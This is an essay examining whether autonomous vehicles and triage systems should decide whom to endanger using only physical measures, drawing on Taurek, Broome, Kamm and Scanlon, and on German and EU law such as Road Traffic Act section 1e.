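# Using physical measures to avoid ranking people in life-and-death decisions by AI

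## The proposal and the argument for it

A machine that steers a car or sorts patients may have to determine which of several people bears a risk of death. Some engineers, lawmakers and ethicists hold that it should do so using only measurable physical quantities, never who the people are. Suppose a self-driving car's brakes fail on a hill, and it must hit either a child on the road ahead or an old man on the gravel verge. It would hit the child at 50 km/h, but the gravel would slow it to 35 km/h before it hit the old man. A program that uses the two people's ages to spare the child would steer onto the gravel and hit the old man. So would a program that uses only the two impact speeds and picks the lower one. If the child and the old man swapped places, the program that uses age would stay on the road and hit the old man at 50 km/h, while the program that uses speed would still take the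 gravel and hit the child at 35 km/h.

A personal characteristic is a fact about who someone is, such as their age, sex, disability, health or social status. A decision rule is person-blind if it takes no such fact as an input. Swapping the people leaves the rule's output unchanged as long as the physical quantities stay the same. Impact speed in the example is a physical proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a judgment about whose life to protect. A person-blind rule can also use facts that are not physical proxies, such as how many people stand on each path. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, make a similar distinction between personal features of the victims and structural features of the situation, including the number of people and whether the car kills by acting or by staying on course.

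Rules of this kind appear in three settings. In traffic, researchers build them into the software that plans a car's path. In disaster triage, when rescuers cannot treat everyone at once, they prioritize patients by vital signs such as breathing rate. In intensive care, hospitals have drawn up plans to rank patients during shortages by a survival score, which uses bodily measurements to predict whether a patient will live. The medical settings fit the definitions slightly less well, because breathing rate is a fact about a patient's current health, and health is a personal characteristic. A defender would answer that the reading shows only how urgently a patient needs help, and nothing about age, rank or past. That answer is weaker for a survival score, which can reflect the effects of a long-standing illness or disability.

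Brake failure is a clear example, but a rare one. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, notes that modern cars' brakes seldom fail without warning, and that a self-driving car can monitor its brakes and require servicing. A European Commission expert group, in its 2020 report *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, treated crash dilemmas as a limit case of risk management, partly because it is hard to say when ordinary driving becomes an unavoidable crash. On this view, the proposal is mostly about how much risk a car's path imposes on each person nearby, such as how much room it leaves a cyclist, and only occasionally about who dies.

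### Excluding, measuring, choosing

The proposal treats three separate operations as one: excluding certain facts, measuring others, and turning the measurements into a choice. A path-planning algorithm from Munich, described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), performs all three. Geisslinger and his colleagues leave age, gender and quality of life out of their model. They then estimate the harm of a possible crash from the speeds and masses of the parties and from the angle and area of impact, and they hold that one can relate speed to severity "independently of any ethical evaluation". Neither step selects a path. To do that, the algorithm scores every available path on the total risk, the inequality of risk between road users, the worst harm anyone might suffer and each party's responsibility for the danger, along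 with comfort and travel time in ordinary driving. The car follows the path with the lowest score. Geisslinger and his colleagues do not say how much weight each consideration should have; they want a social consensus to decide that.

The claim that no ethical evaluation is needed applies only to the measurement. A critic can accept the exclusion but doubt the measurement, or accept both but reject the method of choosing.

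### The four premises

Set out step by step, the argument for the proposal runs:

1. People reasonably disagree about whose life should count for more.
2. So a machine should not rank people by who they are.
3. One can measure some physical quantities without such a ranking.
4. Those quantities are enough to decide.

Therefore a machine that must choose whom to put at risk should decide by those quantities alone, and so by a person-blind rule.

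Premise 1 depends heavily on the word "reasonably". Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, take the idea of reasonable disagreement from the political philosopher John Rawls. Free societies keep producing conflicting religions, philosophies and worldviews that reasonable people hold, so a regulation that binds every citizen cannot rest on just one of them. Varied answers to a questionnaire do not establish reasonable disagreement, since some may come from prejudice. Premise 1 also fails for any characteristic on which people with conflicting worldviews agree. Brändle and Schmidt would base regulation on such shared commitments.

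The appeal to disagreement probably fails for some characteristics, but this does not weaken the proposal. Bigman and Gray gave crash scenarios to about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Of those who had to choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7% saved the women, while 97.9% of those who could also choose to treat both equally did so. Nearly everyone thinks that sex should not count, as the proposal recommends, so there is hardly any disagreement to appeal to.

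The appeal to disagreement applies mainly to age, where many people want a ranking and many do not. Edmond Awad and colleagues ran the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected life-and-death choices from millions of people. They replied to Bigman and Gray that "treat equally" is an attractive option partly because its wording leaves out the killing. They had also let users set a slider for each characteristic, with a midpoint that meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting for gender was the midpoint, but the settings for age leaned clearly towards sparing the young. Each slider started where the user's earlier choices suggested, which may have anchored some answers, but users who moved the age slider still leaned towards the young. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*,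 gave 102 participants cases in which a vehicle's brakes had failed and the impartial option was a concrete rule such as random choice. Participants took that option about 90% of the time when the victims were a man and a woman, and 41% of the time when they were a child and an elderly person.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1 alone, because a society that disagrees can also vote or compromise. Himmelreich, a philosopher whom Brändle and Schmidt discuss, treats the behaviour of self-driving cars as a social choice of this kind. Keeling, another philosopher in the debate, replies that people may collectively choose immoral principles, which would be a reason to reject their choice. To get from disagreement to a ban on ranking, a defender has to argue that no fair procedure could permit a ranking, or give a separate reason for the ban. Premise 2 would fail if someone produced a ranking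 that people across the disputed worldviews could accept, perhaps one that favours young children, and a fair way of adopting it.

Critics can bring two kinds of evidence against premise 3. The first is that the system cannot obtain the quantity when it has to decide. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister, wrote that no technology at the time had all the information needed to assess a crash's impact reliably. The second is that the same physical quantity can mean different levels of danger for different people. In the opening case, a frail old man might be more likely to die at 35 km/h than a child at 50, and then the lower speed would be the more dangerous one. Similarly, Davnall argues that a car that brakes into a group of sturdy young adults may do less harm than one that swerves into a single old person. If errors of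 this kind regularly fall on one group, age still affects who dies even though the program leaves it out. Crash and hospital records broken down by group would show whether this happens.

One case in which the permitted quantities don't distinguish between the options is enough to refute premise 4 as it stands. If the gravel were asphalt, both impacts would come at 50 km/h, and speed would give no reason to choose either path. The best support for the premise is Davnall's argument that a single car with working brakes that cannot avoid a collision should always brake in a straight line, whoever is in front of it. Tyres have limited grip, and a swerve sharp enough to miss someone within the stopping distance risks a skid or a spin and makes for a faster impact. A spinning car may also strike side-on, which is worse for the people inside. Davnall cites a study of drivers in which an impact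 at 30 mph carried a 3% risk of death from the front and 25% from the side. Physical considerations are nearly enough to decide what the car should do in this case, although Davnall is less sure about crashes that involve several vehicles.

Even so, it settles the matter only for a designer who already wants the least risky manoeuvre, and that aim does not come from measurement. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a paper on planning a car's motion by risk, acknowledges that driving ethics is hard to define objectively and therefore hard to measure. Premise 4 is easier to defend if it is read as the claim that the quantities are enough once people have agreed on a decision rule, which is an instruction for turning the permitted facts into a choice, such as "save the most lives" or "choose at random".

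### Reasons for the proposal

German ethicists and lawyers usually object to ranking people on the ground of equal dignity. The German commission rejected any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, said in TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that human dignity is inviolable and that programmers therefore may not single out a victim by such traits. This reason would hold even if everybody agreed on a ranking, so it can support premise 2 even if premise 1 fails.

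Disagreement about values also matters in practice because everyone has to share the road with these cars. Someone who rejects the manufacturer's view of whose life matters more cannot avoid the cars.

Another reason is that one program decides many cases. A driver's reflex affects one crash, whereas a manufacturer's design, as Davnall points out, applies to every car of the model. Liu warns in the *UC Davis Law Review*'s online edition that coordinated behaviour across fleets can persistently shift burdens onto the same categories of people.

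Measurements are also easier to audit than judgments of worth, because an investigator can check a logged impact speed against the wreck. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* notes the public's fear that developers might have cars select their collisions by hidden criteria, and it recommends recording and reviewing what happens in a dilemma.

Finally, a car must act in a split second on what its camera captures. Davnall argues that sensors cannot detect a pedestrian's health or life history, and that even age is hard to judge reliably by sight. Bigman and Gray add that ignoring personal features suits what the cars can currently do.

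Designers who leave age out because the car cannot detect it will soon need another reason. *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a system in which one AI model turns the image from the car's camera into a written description. A second model uses that description, together with the recorded movements of car and pedestrian, to classify the pedestrian as a child, an adult or a senior and to infer whether that person will give way. If the person is not expected to give way, the car's trigger distance for emergency braking is 9.35 metres for an adult, 11.22 for a senior and 13.09 for a child. In simulation, this cut conflicts between car and pedestrian by 60% for children and 54.5% for seniors, compared with using one distance for everyone. Age is easier to judge in simulation than on a real street in the rain, and the system does not assess health or social status.

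The same system shows a gap between premise 2 and the conclusion. A car that brakes earlier for a child ranks nobody, because it is not choosing between the child and someone else. A person-blind rule would still forbid this, because the car uses age as an input. A ban on ranking people is therefore narrower than a ban on using personal characteristics, and anyone who supports the wider ban has to justify it even though it might lead to more children being killed.

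### Neutral between persons, neutral between values

A rule is neutral between persons if nobody's identity affects the output. Neutrality between values is far more demanding, since it requires that the rule favour none of the competing views about what matters in such a choice. The guidelines of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving treat all people alike, so they are neutral between persons, but they are not meant to be neutral between values. Under them, designers should accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. This puts human life above everything else, a view most people share.

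There is less agreement on how to treat the people themselves. In the case of the child on the road and the old man on the gravel, a program that picks the lower impact speed puts reducing harm first. Somebody who thinks both people deserve an equal chance of survival would have the car draw lots, and somebody who thinks a car should never turn towards a bystander would keep it on the road. All three rules are person-blind, but they can lead the car to hit different people, and measuring speed can't settle which rule is right. Critics who say a neutral-looking measure hides a choice of values have this sort of case in mind, and they can accept that the measure is neutral between persons.

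The distinction also bears on premise 1. People disagree about whose life should count for more, and also about whether to minimise harm or share the risk equally. If the first disagreement is a reason to keep a ranking of persons out of the machine, it is hard to see why the second is not a reason to keep a decision rule out too.

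## Why ignoring who people are does not yet decide anything

Person-blind rules are impartial between people, but impartiality requires less than it seems to. As the moral philosopher Bernard Gert defined it in *Impartiality* (2005), someone acts impartially towards a group, in a certain respect, if their actions in that respect do not depend at all on which members of the group gain or lose. A teacher might be impartial when she grades her students' exams but not when she calls on them in class. The definition excludes one influence on a decision without specifying what should determine the decision instead.

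Gert gives the example of a disgruntled baseball umpire who changes the strike zone every three innings. The strike zone is the area a pitch must pass through to count as a strike. He starts with the widest zone, goes to the narrowest and then back, without regard to which team benefits. He is a bad umpire because he judges identical pitches differently in the first inning and the fifth, but he is still impartial between the two teams. An impartial choice can also be wrong because it ignores something important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes a parent who promises a family heirloom to one of two sons, then tosses a coin to decide which of them gets it.

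Paulo and colleagues apply Gert's account to self-driving cars. Suppose a car is heading towards a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. Impartiality rules out choosing by sex, but it doesn't determine which of them the car should hit, so the designer has to add a decision rule. Paulo and colleagues use a strict sense of impartiality, in which no difference between the individuals may count. In a looser sense, morally relevant differences may count, so even a preference for doctors over criminals might pass as impartial, because doctors do more for society. But somebody would have to decide which differences are relevant, and the proposal is meant to avoid that decision.

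### Five rules and three cases

Paulo and colleagues mention five decision rules that are compatible with impartiality. Without considering who the people are, the car could save as many lives as possible, choose at random, stay on course instead of intervening, alternate between staying on course and swerving, or always swerve the same way.

To compare the rules, suppose that the car's brakes have failed, that anyone it hits will die, and that the impact speed is the same on every path. In the first case, one person stands ahead and another to the right. In the second, three people stand ahead and one to the right. In the third, which comes from Paulo and colleagues, a mother and her child will both die if the car stays on course, while a swerve to the left kills only the child and a swerve to the right kills only the mother. For the last rule, assume the fixed direction is to the right.

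| Decision rule | One against one | Three ahead, one to the right | Mother and child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | No answer, since one person dies either way | The one dies | The car swerves, but the rule does not settle which way |
| Choose at random | Each has a 50% chance of dying | 50% chance that the three die, 50% that the one dies | One chance in three each that the child dies, the mother dies or both die |
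| Do not intervene | The person ahead dies | The three die | Both die |
| Alternate | The person ahead dies in one crash, the person to the right in the next | The three die in one crash, the one in the next | Both die in one crash; in the next, one of them dies, but the rule does not settle which |
| Always swerve right | The person to the right dies | The one dies | The mother dies |

At least two of the rules disagree in every case. In the second case, saving the most lives and always swerving right lead to the same result only because of where people happen to stand. If the three people were on the right and the one person ahead, always swerving right would kill three and staying on course would kill one.

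Some of these rules hardly look like equal treatment. Under the rule against intervening, the person ahead dies only because she is in the way, and she never had the same chance of surviving as the person beside the road. The rule is still impartial, which is why Paulo and colleagues avoid the word "equality" for what all five rules share. Alternation resembles the umpire's behaviour, because the car handles two identical crashes differently without favouring anyone.

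Designers can also combine rules. In the case of the mother and child, the car could rule out the path on which both die and then choose at random between the two swerves. Each of them would then have a one in two chance of surviving, compared with one in three if the car chose at random among all three paths and none if it stayed on course. Neither therefore has a reason to prefer those alternatives. Choosing between one person and three is harder, because any change that improves the chances of the three makes things worse for the one.

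There are also practical reasons for some of the rules. An article in ERCIM News, a European computing magazine, considers a car that brakes hard but never swerves, which is close to the rule against intervening and is simple to implement. If people knew that cars swerved to save the larger number, an attacker could make a car kill somebody by jumping in front of it or by fooling its object detection. A pedestrian might also leap out of the way in the same direction as the car swerves. (Staying on course was also the most popular of the three rules in Paulo and colleagues' survey.) These are good reasons, but they depend on predicting how people will behave. A designer would still have to judge whether avoiding such attacks is worth two extra deaths whenever three people are ahead and one is to the side.

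Impartial designers could therefore choose different rules. Gert expected this, since reasonable people who favour nobody can still rank evils such as death, pain and disability differently. He points out that if impartiality guaranteed agreement, a fully informed Supreme Court could split only if at least one justice was partial.

So premise 4 fails even if the car's measurements are complete. Defenders of the premise might answer that saving the most lives is so obviously right that it hardly counts as another value judgment.

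### Do numbers matter?

Counting the people on each path is as objective as measuring the car's speed. But concluding that the car should spare the larger number takes a further step, which Taurek (1977) rejected in *Should the Numbers Count?* He imagines someone who owns a small supply of a drug that six people will die without. One of them needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth each. Most people think the owner should save the five, other things being equal, because five deaths are worse than one, but Taurek asks for whom they are worse.

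Suppose the drug belongs to the person who needs all of it, whom Taurek calls David. Each of the five would be worse off if the five died, and David would be worse off if he died. Taurek believes that David does nothing wrong if he keeps the drug, and can't think of any reason the five could give David to prefer his own death. If David may save himself, Taurek argues, then another owner with no special obligations to the five may take David's side and save him. In that case, there is no general duty to save the larger number.

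Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate ethics*, questions the step from David to the other owner. In his version, somebody can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Taurek's argument assumes that we ought to do whatever the man with the threatened arm ought to do, and Parfit asks whether some difference between us and him could make that false. One plausible difference is that the arm is his, and morality may allow people to favour their own bodies without allowing outsiders to do it for them. A car's software has no body to protect and no friend on the road, so this part of Taurek's argument gives little support to a machine that ignores numbers.

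Taurek also argues that the losses of different people do not add up, and this would apply to a machine. If many people each have a minor headache, nobody has a migraine. Likewise, when five people die, none of them loses more than David would lose by dying. If a fire threatened six objects that Taurek valued equally, he would save five from one room rather than one from another, because the five are worth five times as much to him. But he cares about people because of what each of them stands to lose, so he finds no reason to save five people rather than one. He would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance, and he would do the same between one person and fifty.

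Few people would accept Taurek's conclusion. The usual reason for rejecting it is that separate losses add up to something worse, even though nobody suffers the total. Most people probably believe this, and it may well be true, but it is a moral belief rather than a measurement.

The drug case also differs from a crash, because whoever goes without the drug dies of an illness, while a car that swerves kills someone who was in no danger. Someone could give the drug to the five and still refuse to turn the car. German lawyers disagree about whether a car may sacrifice some people to save others.

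### Breaking the tie

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have tried to show, without adding up losses, that a rescuer must save the larger group. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett 2009) sets out their argument with three people. If Alan alone needs a medicine, a rescuer who can easily help must give it to him. If Bob needs it as well and there is enough for only one of them, the reasons balance and the rescuer may save either. Now suppose Christine is also dying, and she and Bob each need only half the medicine, while Alan needs all of it. If the rescuer could still choose either side, Christine could complain that her life had made no difference.

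Scanlon concludes that Christine's need must at least break the tie. Kamm describes the procedure as balancing each person on one side against one on the other, so that those left over help determine which group the rescuer should save. With one person against three, two of the three have nobody opposite them, so the three are certain to survive and the one has no chance.

Doggett thinks that Christine's complaint fails. Even on a view like Taurek's, her arrival makes a difference, because the rescuer may now save her and must do so if he saves Bob. Doggett also asks what else could break a tie. In his example, the rescuer can save only one of two dying people, Fred and George. George needs slightly less medicine, and the remainder would save Helga's finger. Kamm and Doggett agree that the rescuer may still save Fred. But if Christine's life strengthens the case for saving Bob, it is hard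 to see why Helga's finger doesn't strengthen the case for saving George. Doggett accepts that saving someone's legs would break the tie, but he wants Kamm and Scanlon to explain how large a loss has to be, and why.

*How to count sore throats*, a paper in the journal *Analysis*, discusses a choice between saving one life and saving a different life while also curing a sore throat. It defends tossing a coin, because otherwise someone has to give up a 50% chance of living to cure a sore throat. This argument is convincing for a sore throat, but its implications for a lost hand are less clear.

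The same problem could arise in software that always takes the path with the least total harm. Suppose each of two paths would kill one person, and the first would also bruise a cyclist. The software would take the second path to avoid the bruise, so the person on it would lose the even chance of survival that a coin toss would have given them.

### Lotteries

A weighted lottery gives each group a chance of rescue proportional to its size, so every person affects the odds but the larger group is not certain to win. With one person against three, the rescuer draws one of four tickets, one for each person, and saves the whole group of the person drawn. The single person has a 25% chance of surviving and each of the three has a 75% chance. Jens Timmermann, one of the philosophers Doggett discusses, holds that a rescuer must decide this way.

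Scanlon replies that the only reason to give the larger group better odds is the positive value of saving each person. He argues that once the rescuer has fully counted that value on both sides, saving the larger group is not unfair to the person who dies, and there is no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" by drawing lots.

The three procedures compare as follows when one person is on one side and three are on the other.

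| Procedure | Chance that the one survives | Chance that each of the three survives | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Weighted lottery | 25% | 75% | 1.5 |
| Save the larger group | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The averages follow from the chances. With a coin toss, three people die half the time and one person dies the other half. With the weighted lottery, three die in a quarter of cases and one dies in the rest.

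The philosopher and economist John Broome developed the best-known argument that lotteries can be fair. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome's theory concerns claims, which are reasons to give someone a good that are also duties owed to that person. Fairness requires treating equal claims equally. If all four people have an equal claim to be saved, the only perfectly fair option is to save nobody. Broome doesn't recommend this, because fairness is only one consideration and the good of saving lives can outweigh it. A lottery is a partial solution. Some people still live and others die, but everyone has had the same chance, which makes it fairer than simply choosing a side.

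This explains why drawing lots seems right in the one-against-one case. A coin toss and a fixed rule both leave one person dead, so a rule that only adds up results gives no reason to prefer the toss. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argues that a utilitarian approach is inadequate for this and other reasons that concern fairness.

Even an equal lottery rests on a judgment about people, namely that their claims are equally strong. Piller points out that whether they are depends on what people have a claim to. If sick people have a claim to medical treatment, the young and the old have equal claims, but if everyone has a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have a stronger one. A designer who gives a child and an old man equal odds has taken a position on this question, even if the program never uses their ages.

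The main objection to lotteries between groups of unequal size is that whoever chooses them knowingly accepts more deaths. Over 1,000 crashes with one person on one side and three on the other, tossing a coin would kill about 2,000 people and a weighted lottery about 1,500, while always sparing the three would kill 1,000. With one person against fifty, a coin toss would kill an average of 25.5 people per crash instead of one. A manufacturer that programs a fleet can work out the extra deaths in advance.

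Taurek would not accept that these totals matter, but Broome does. *Kamm on fairness* (Broome, 1998) argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that one should save the five without tossing it because the greater good overrides fairness. This seems the most reasonable position. It allows a car to draw lots when the numbers are equal, since this loses no additional lives, but does not require it to draw lots between saving three people and saving one.

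The right choice is less clear when the groups are large and nearly equal. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* holds that numbers count but that a coin toss also has moral value, which might outweigh saving one more life in a choice between 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001. Kamm and Scanlon's tie-breaking argument would favour the larger group even here. According to Piller, on Broome's view people must judge in each situation how much fairness to give up for how much benefit, and no algorithm can do this for them. That view is hard to apply to a self-driving car, because its designers have to set the trade-off before they know the situation.

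### A rule that people could accept in advance

Taurek himself describes a way to justify saving the larger number without claiming that more deaths are worse. A volcano erupts on an island, and the captain of the only Coast Guard ship nearby must choose between many people at the north end and a few at the south. Tossing a coin seems absurd. Taurek explains this by saying that the ship isn't the captain's own. The islanders have an equal claim on it, and they could have agreed beforehand on how he should use it. If none of them knew where they would be during an eruption, each would want the ship to go to the larger group, because that gives everyone the best chance of rescue.

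Public roads are more like the ship than like a private supply of medicine. Suppose a car will be able to spare either one person or three, and someone is equally likely to be any of the four. Her chance of surviving is 50% if the car tosses a coin, 62.5% if it uses a lottery weighted by group size, and 75% if it spares the larger group. She can therefore prefer the last rule purely for her own safety, without accepting that the losses of strangers add up or that her life would be worth less than theirs if she turned out to be the person alone.

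Taurek also saw where this justification fails. If most islanders live in the north and a few live in the south, the southerners know that they will nearly always be the smaller group, so the rule gives them less than an equal share in the ship. The same could be true of people who usually cycle alone. If a car has to hit either a cyclist or a wall, and hitting the wall would kill its three passengers, a rule that spares the larger number directs the car at the cyclist. That rule would favor people who mostly travel in full cars over lone cyclists.

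Premise 4 requires a decision rule that settles whether numbers count, what to do when they are equal, how serious an injury must be to break a tie, and whether turning the car towards someone is worse than leaving it on course. The case for such a rule is strongest when it improves everyone's chances, as with the mother and child, or when people do not know which side they will be on. If some people do know, as the lone cyclist might, the defender must also explain why they should accept a rule that predictably puts them at greater risk.

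## What German and European law forbids

German traffic law includes one part of the proposal, the exclusion of personal characteristics, and the European Union has a similar clause. The wording goes back to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission, whose fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. It published twenty rules in 2017, and Rules 7 to 9 deal with unavoidable crashes.

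### Property, lives and the limits of programming

Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The commission recognized that following it could still hurt people, since a car that damages property to protect somebody might cause an oil spill from a road tanker or cut off a city's electricity. It kept the rule because cars can't yet predict the consequences of hitting a tanker, but they can follow the rule with existing technology, and it should prevent the most harm in most cases.

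Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. These choices depend on the actual situation, including how the people involved behave, and the commission concluded that nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. Its reasoning relies on German criminal law, which distinguishes whether an act is unlawful from whether the person who did it is culpable. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may decide, given the circumstances, that he is not culpable.

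Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes a case of this kind that the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel published in 1951. A runaway freight car is heading for a crowded passenger train, and a railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel argued that the official was not culpable. But he was judging one person's act after the event, whereas a manufacturer decides in advance, with time to deliberate, what every car it sells will do. In Rule 8, the commission warns against turning such judgments into instructions for cars. It wanted a public agency to collect the lessons of real crashes instead.

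### The four parts of Rule 9

Rule 9 begins with a strict ban on any distinction by personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. This part of the rule supports the proposal, and the commission did not qualify it.

The rule next bans offsetting lives, which means sacrificing some people to save others, usually a greater number. If three people stand ahead of a car with failed brakes and one person stands to the right, the car may not swerve into the one to save the three. Yet the next sentence of the rule says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Taken at face value, the two sentences conflict, because a program written to keep injuries as low as possible would swerve to the right.

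The last part of the rule protects bystanders. People who help to create the risks of traffic, such as a passenger who has chosen to travel by car, must not sacrifice people who do not, such as somebody sitting outside a café. This is compatible with a person-blind rule, because if the two people changed places, the protection would go to whoever was now outside the café.

The commission also held that nobody may impose on a car's user a duty to give up his life for others. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. A human driver could decide to risk his own life, but the commission objected to a programmer making that decision for him, and said that a state that prescribed it would be acting paternalistically. The car may therefore sacrifice neither its passenger nor uninvolved people. The commission did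 not define who counts as uninvolved, so it is unclear whether the term covers children playing in the road, or a cyclist, who creates some risk but much less than a car does.

### The judgment on hijacked aircraft

In February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision of the Aviation Security Act that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that using the innocent people on board as mere instruments for saving people on the ground violated human dignity, which Article 1(1) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, declares inviolable. The Ethics Commission acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute this position, but it told lawmakers to observe it and used it as the basis for the ban on offsetting.

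The commission then argued that cars are different because nobody knows who the victims will be when a programmer writes the software. A program that minimises the number of victims could therefore be compatible with human dignity if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". The program would also have been in the interest of the people it later sacrifices, until the crash singled them out. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but harms a few people whom no one can identify beforehand. Taurek's islanders reason similarly when they agree that the rescue ship should go to the larger group.

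The outcome depends on how strictly "in equal measure" is read. Suppose a program that spares the larger group cuts a car passenger's yearly risk of dying by 50% and a lone cyclist's by 10%. Both are safer, but not equally. Under a strict reading the program fails, and so would nearly every other program, because people travel in different ways. It would pass under a looser reading, which requires only that everybody's risk fall. A program that made cycling more dangerous in order to protect people in full cars would fail under both readings.

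The commission did not draw the obvious conclusion from this argument. It classified every killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong and repeated that lives must not be offset against one another, even in an emergency. But it added that matters may be different when several people are already in immediate danger, and that it then seems reasonable to require the course of action in which the fewest people would die. Its members did not reach a consensus on this point and recommended further study.

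The mother and child of the previous section fit that description, since both will die unless the car swerves. Kirchmair also applies it to a car that is about to kill three people and could be redirected to hit only one or two. If those one or two people were safe until the car turned towards them, the ban on offsetting forbids very little. His description of the commission's explanation as confused seems fair.

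In the report itself, the commission attempted a reconciliation by comparing crash software to an airbag. When an airbag malfunctions and kills somebody, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to prevent such deaths. By analogy, a company could install a program that reduces injuries overall, although each death it causes would still be a wrong. The analogy works well for software that brakes early and keeps its distance, but it is less convincing for an instruction to swerve into the smaller group, because a car that follows this instruction has done what its designers intended, whereas the airbag malfunctioned.

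Kirchmair thinks the aircraft was the wrong comparison. Shooting down a plane kills the passengers on purpose and with near certainty, whereas crash software compares the chances of avoiding harm on different paths. Everyone who uses the roads also faces a similar risk, unlike the people in a hijacked plane and the people in the stadium it is heading for. He cites *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011), in which the European Court of Human Rights considered the gas that Russian forces used to end a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre. The court found that using the potentially lethal gas did not in itself violate the right to life, and the decisive factor was that the hostages had a real chance of survival. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages themselves, whereas turning a car towards a bystander is not meant to save the bystander.

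His point about probability is a good one for today's cars, but it weakens as predictions improve. A 95% chance of killing someone is morally close to certainty. In one respect the bystander has a stronger complaint than the airline passengers, because they would probably have died anyway when the hijackers crashed the plane, while she was in no danger until the car swerved.

### What became law

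In July 2021 Germany added section 1e to its Road Traffic Act. Subsection 2, number 2 requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to different legal interests is unavoidable, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it must not provide for further weighting by personal characteristics.

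A 2022 decree added the technical requirements, and the EU adopted its own rules the same year. The table shows what happened to each part of Rule 9.

| Part of Rule 9 (2017) | German Act and decree (2021–2022) | EU regulation (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| No distinction by personal features | No weighting by personal characteristics when lives are at risk either way | The same |
| No offsetting of victims | No rule | No rule |
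| General programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm, with no mention of numbers | The system must minimise risks to occupants and other road users, with no mention of numbers |
| Those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved | Protection of others must not rank below protection of occupants | The same |

Parliament thus kept the ban on personal characteristics and left out the ban on offsetting. As Kirchmair points out, it did not create a duty to save the larger number either. The number of people on a path is not a personal characteristic of any of them, so section 1e does not prevent a car from counting them.

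That does not make offsetting lawful, because the constitution still applies. In the notes to its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the German government (Bundesregierung) stressed that any rule on such dilemmas has to respect human dignity and the right to life. Most German legal scholars think that human dignity strictly forbids offsetting. Eric Hilgendorf, who chaired the commission's working group on unavoidable harm, takes a middle position. He holds that saving many people cannot justify killing one, but that there are degrees of wrong and that we must keep the number of deaths as low as possible. Scholars are divided in Austria, whose constitution does not explicitly guarantee dignity as Germany's does.

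The 2022 decree requires the car to avoid collisions where it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers neither its occupants nor anyone else. This duty does not cover swerving into one person to save three, so the car can brake, stay in its lane and hit the three without breaching it. The decree has no rule on whether a manufacturer may still program the car to swerve in that case.

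The decree's rule on occupants is nicknamed the "Mercedes rule" because of a Mercedes official's remark about such cases, which drew public criticism. If the car can save its occupants only by endangering other people, it must not treat protecting those people as less important. The rule forbids a manufacturer to put its customers first, but not to put them last. In the earlier example, a car must hit either a cyclist or a wall, and hitting the wall would kill its three passengers. The car may not steer at the cyclist on the ground that the three are its passengers. It might still do so on the ground that three is more than one, in which case the rule doesn't protect the cyclist.

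In 2026 the research service of the Bundestag (2026), Germany's parliament, still described the country as an international pioneer in legislation on automated driving.

### The European Union, the United Nations and other countries

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Under an annex to the regulation, where a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The regulation covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves.

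The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026, mainly to let manufacturers sell unlimited numbers of self-parking cars. Until then, they could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type each year. The amendment left the clause on personal characteristics unchanged. It also limited self-parking cars to 30 km/h and required them to avoid every collision with anyone who crosses their path. At such speeds a car can nearly always stop, so the question of whom to hit rarely arises.

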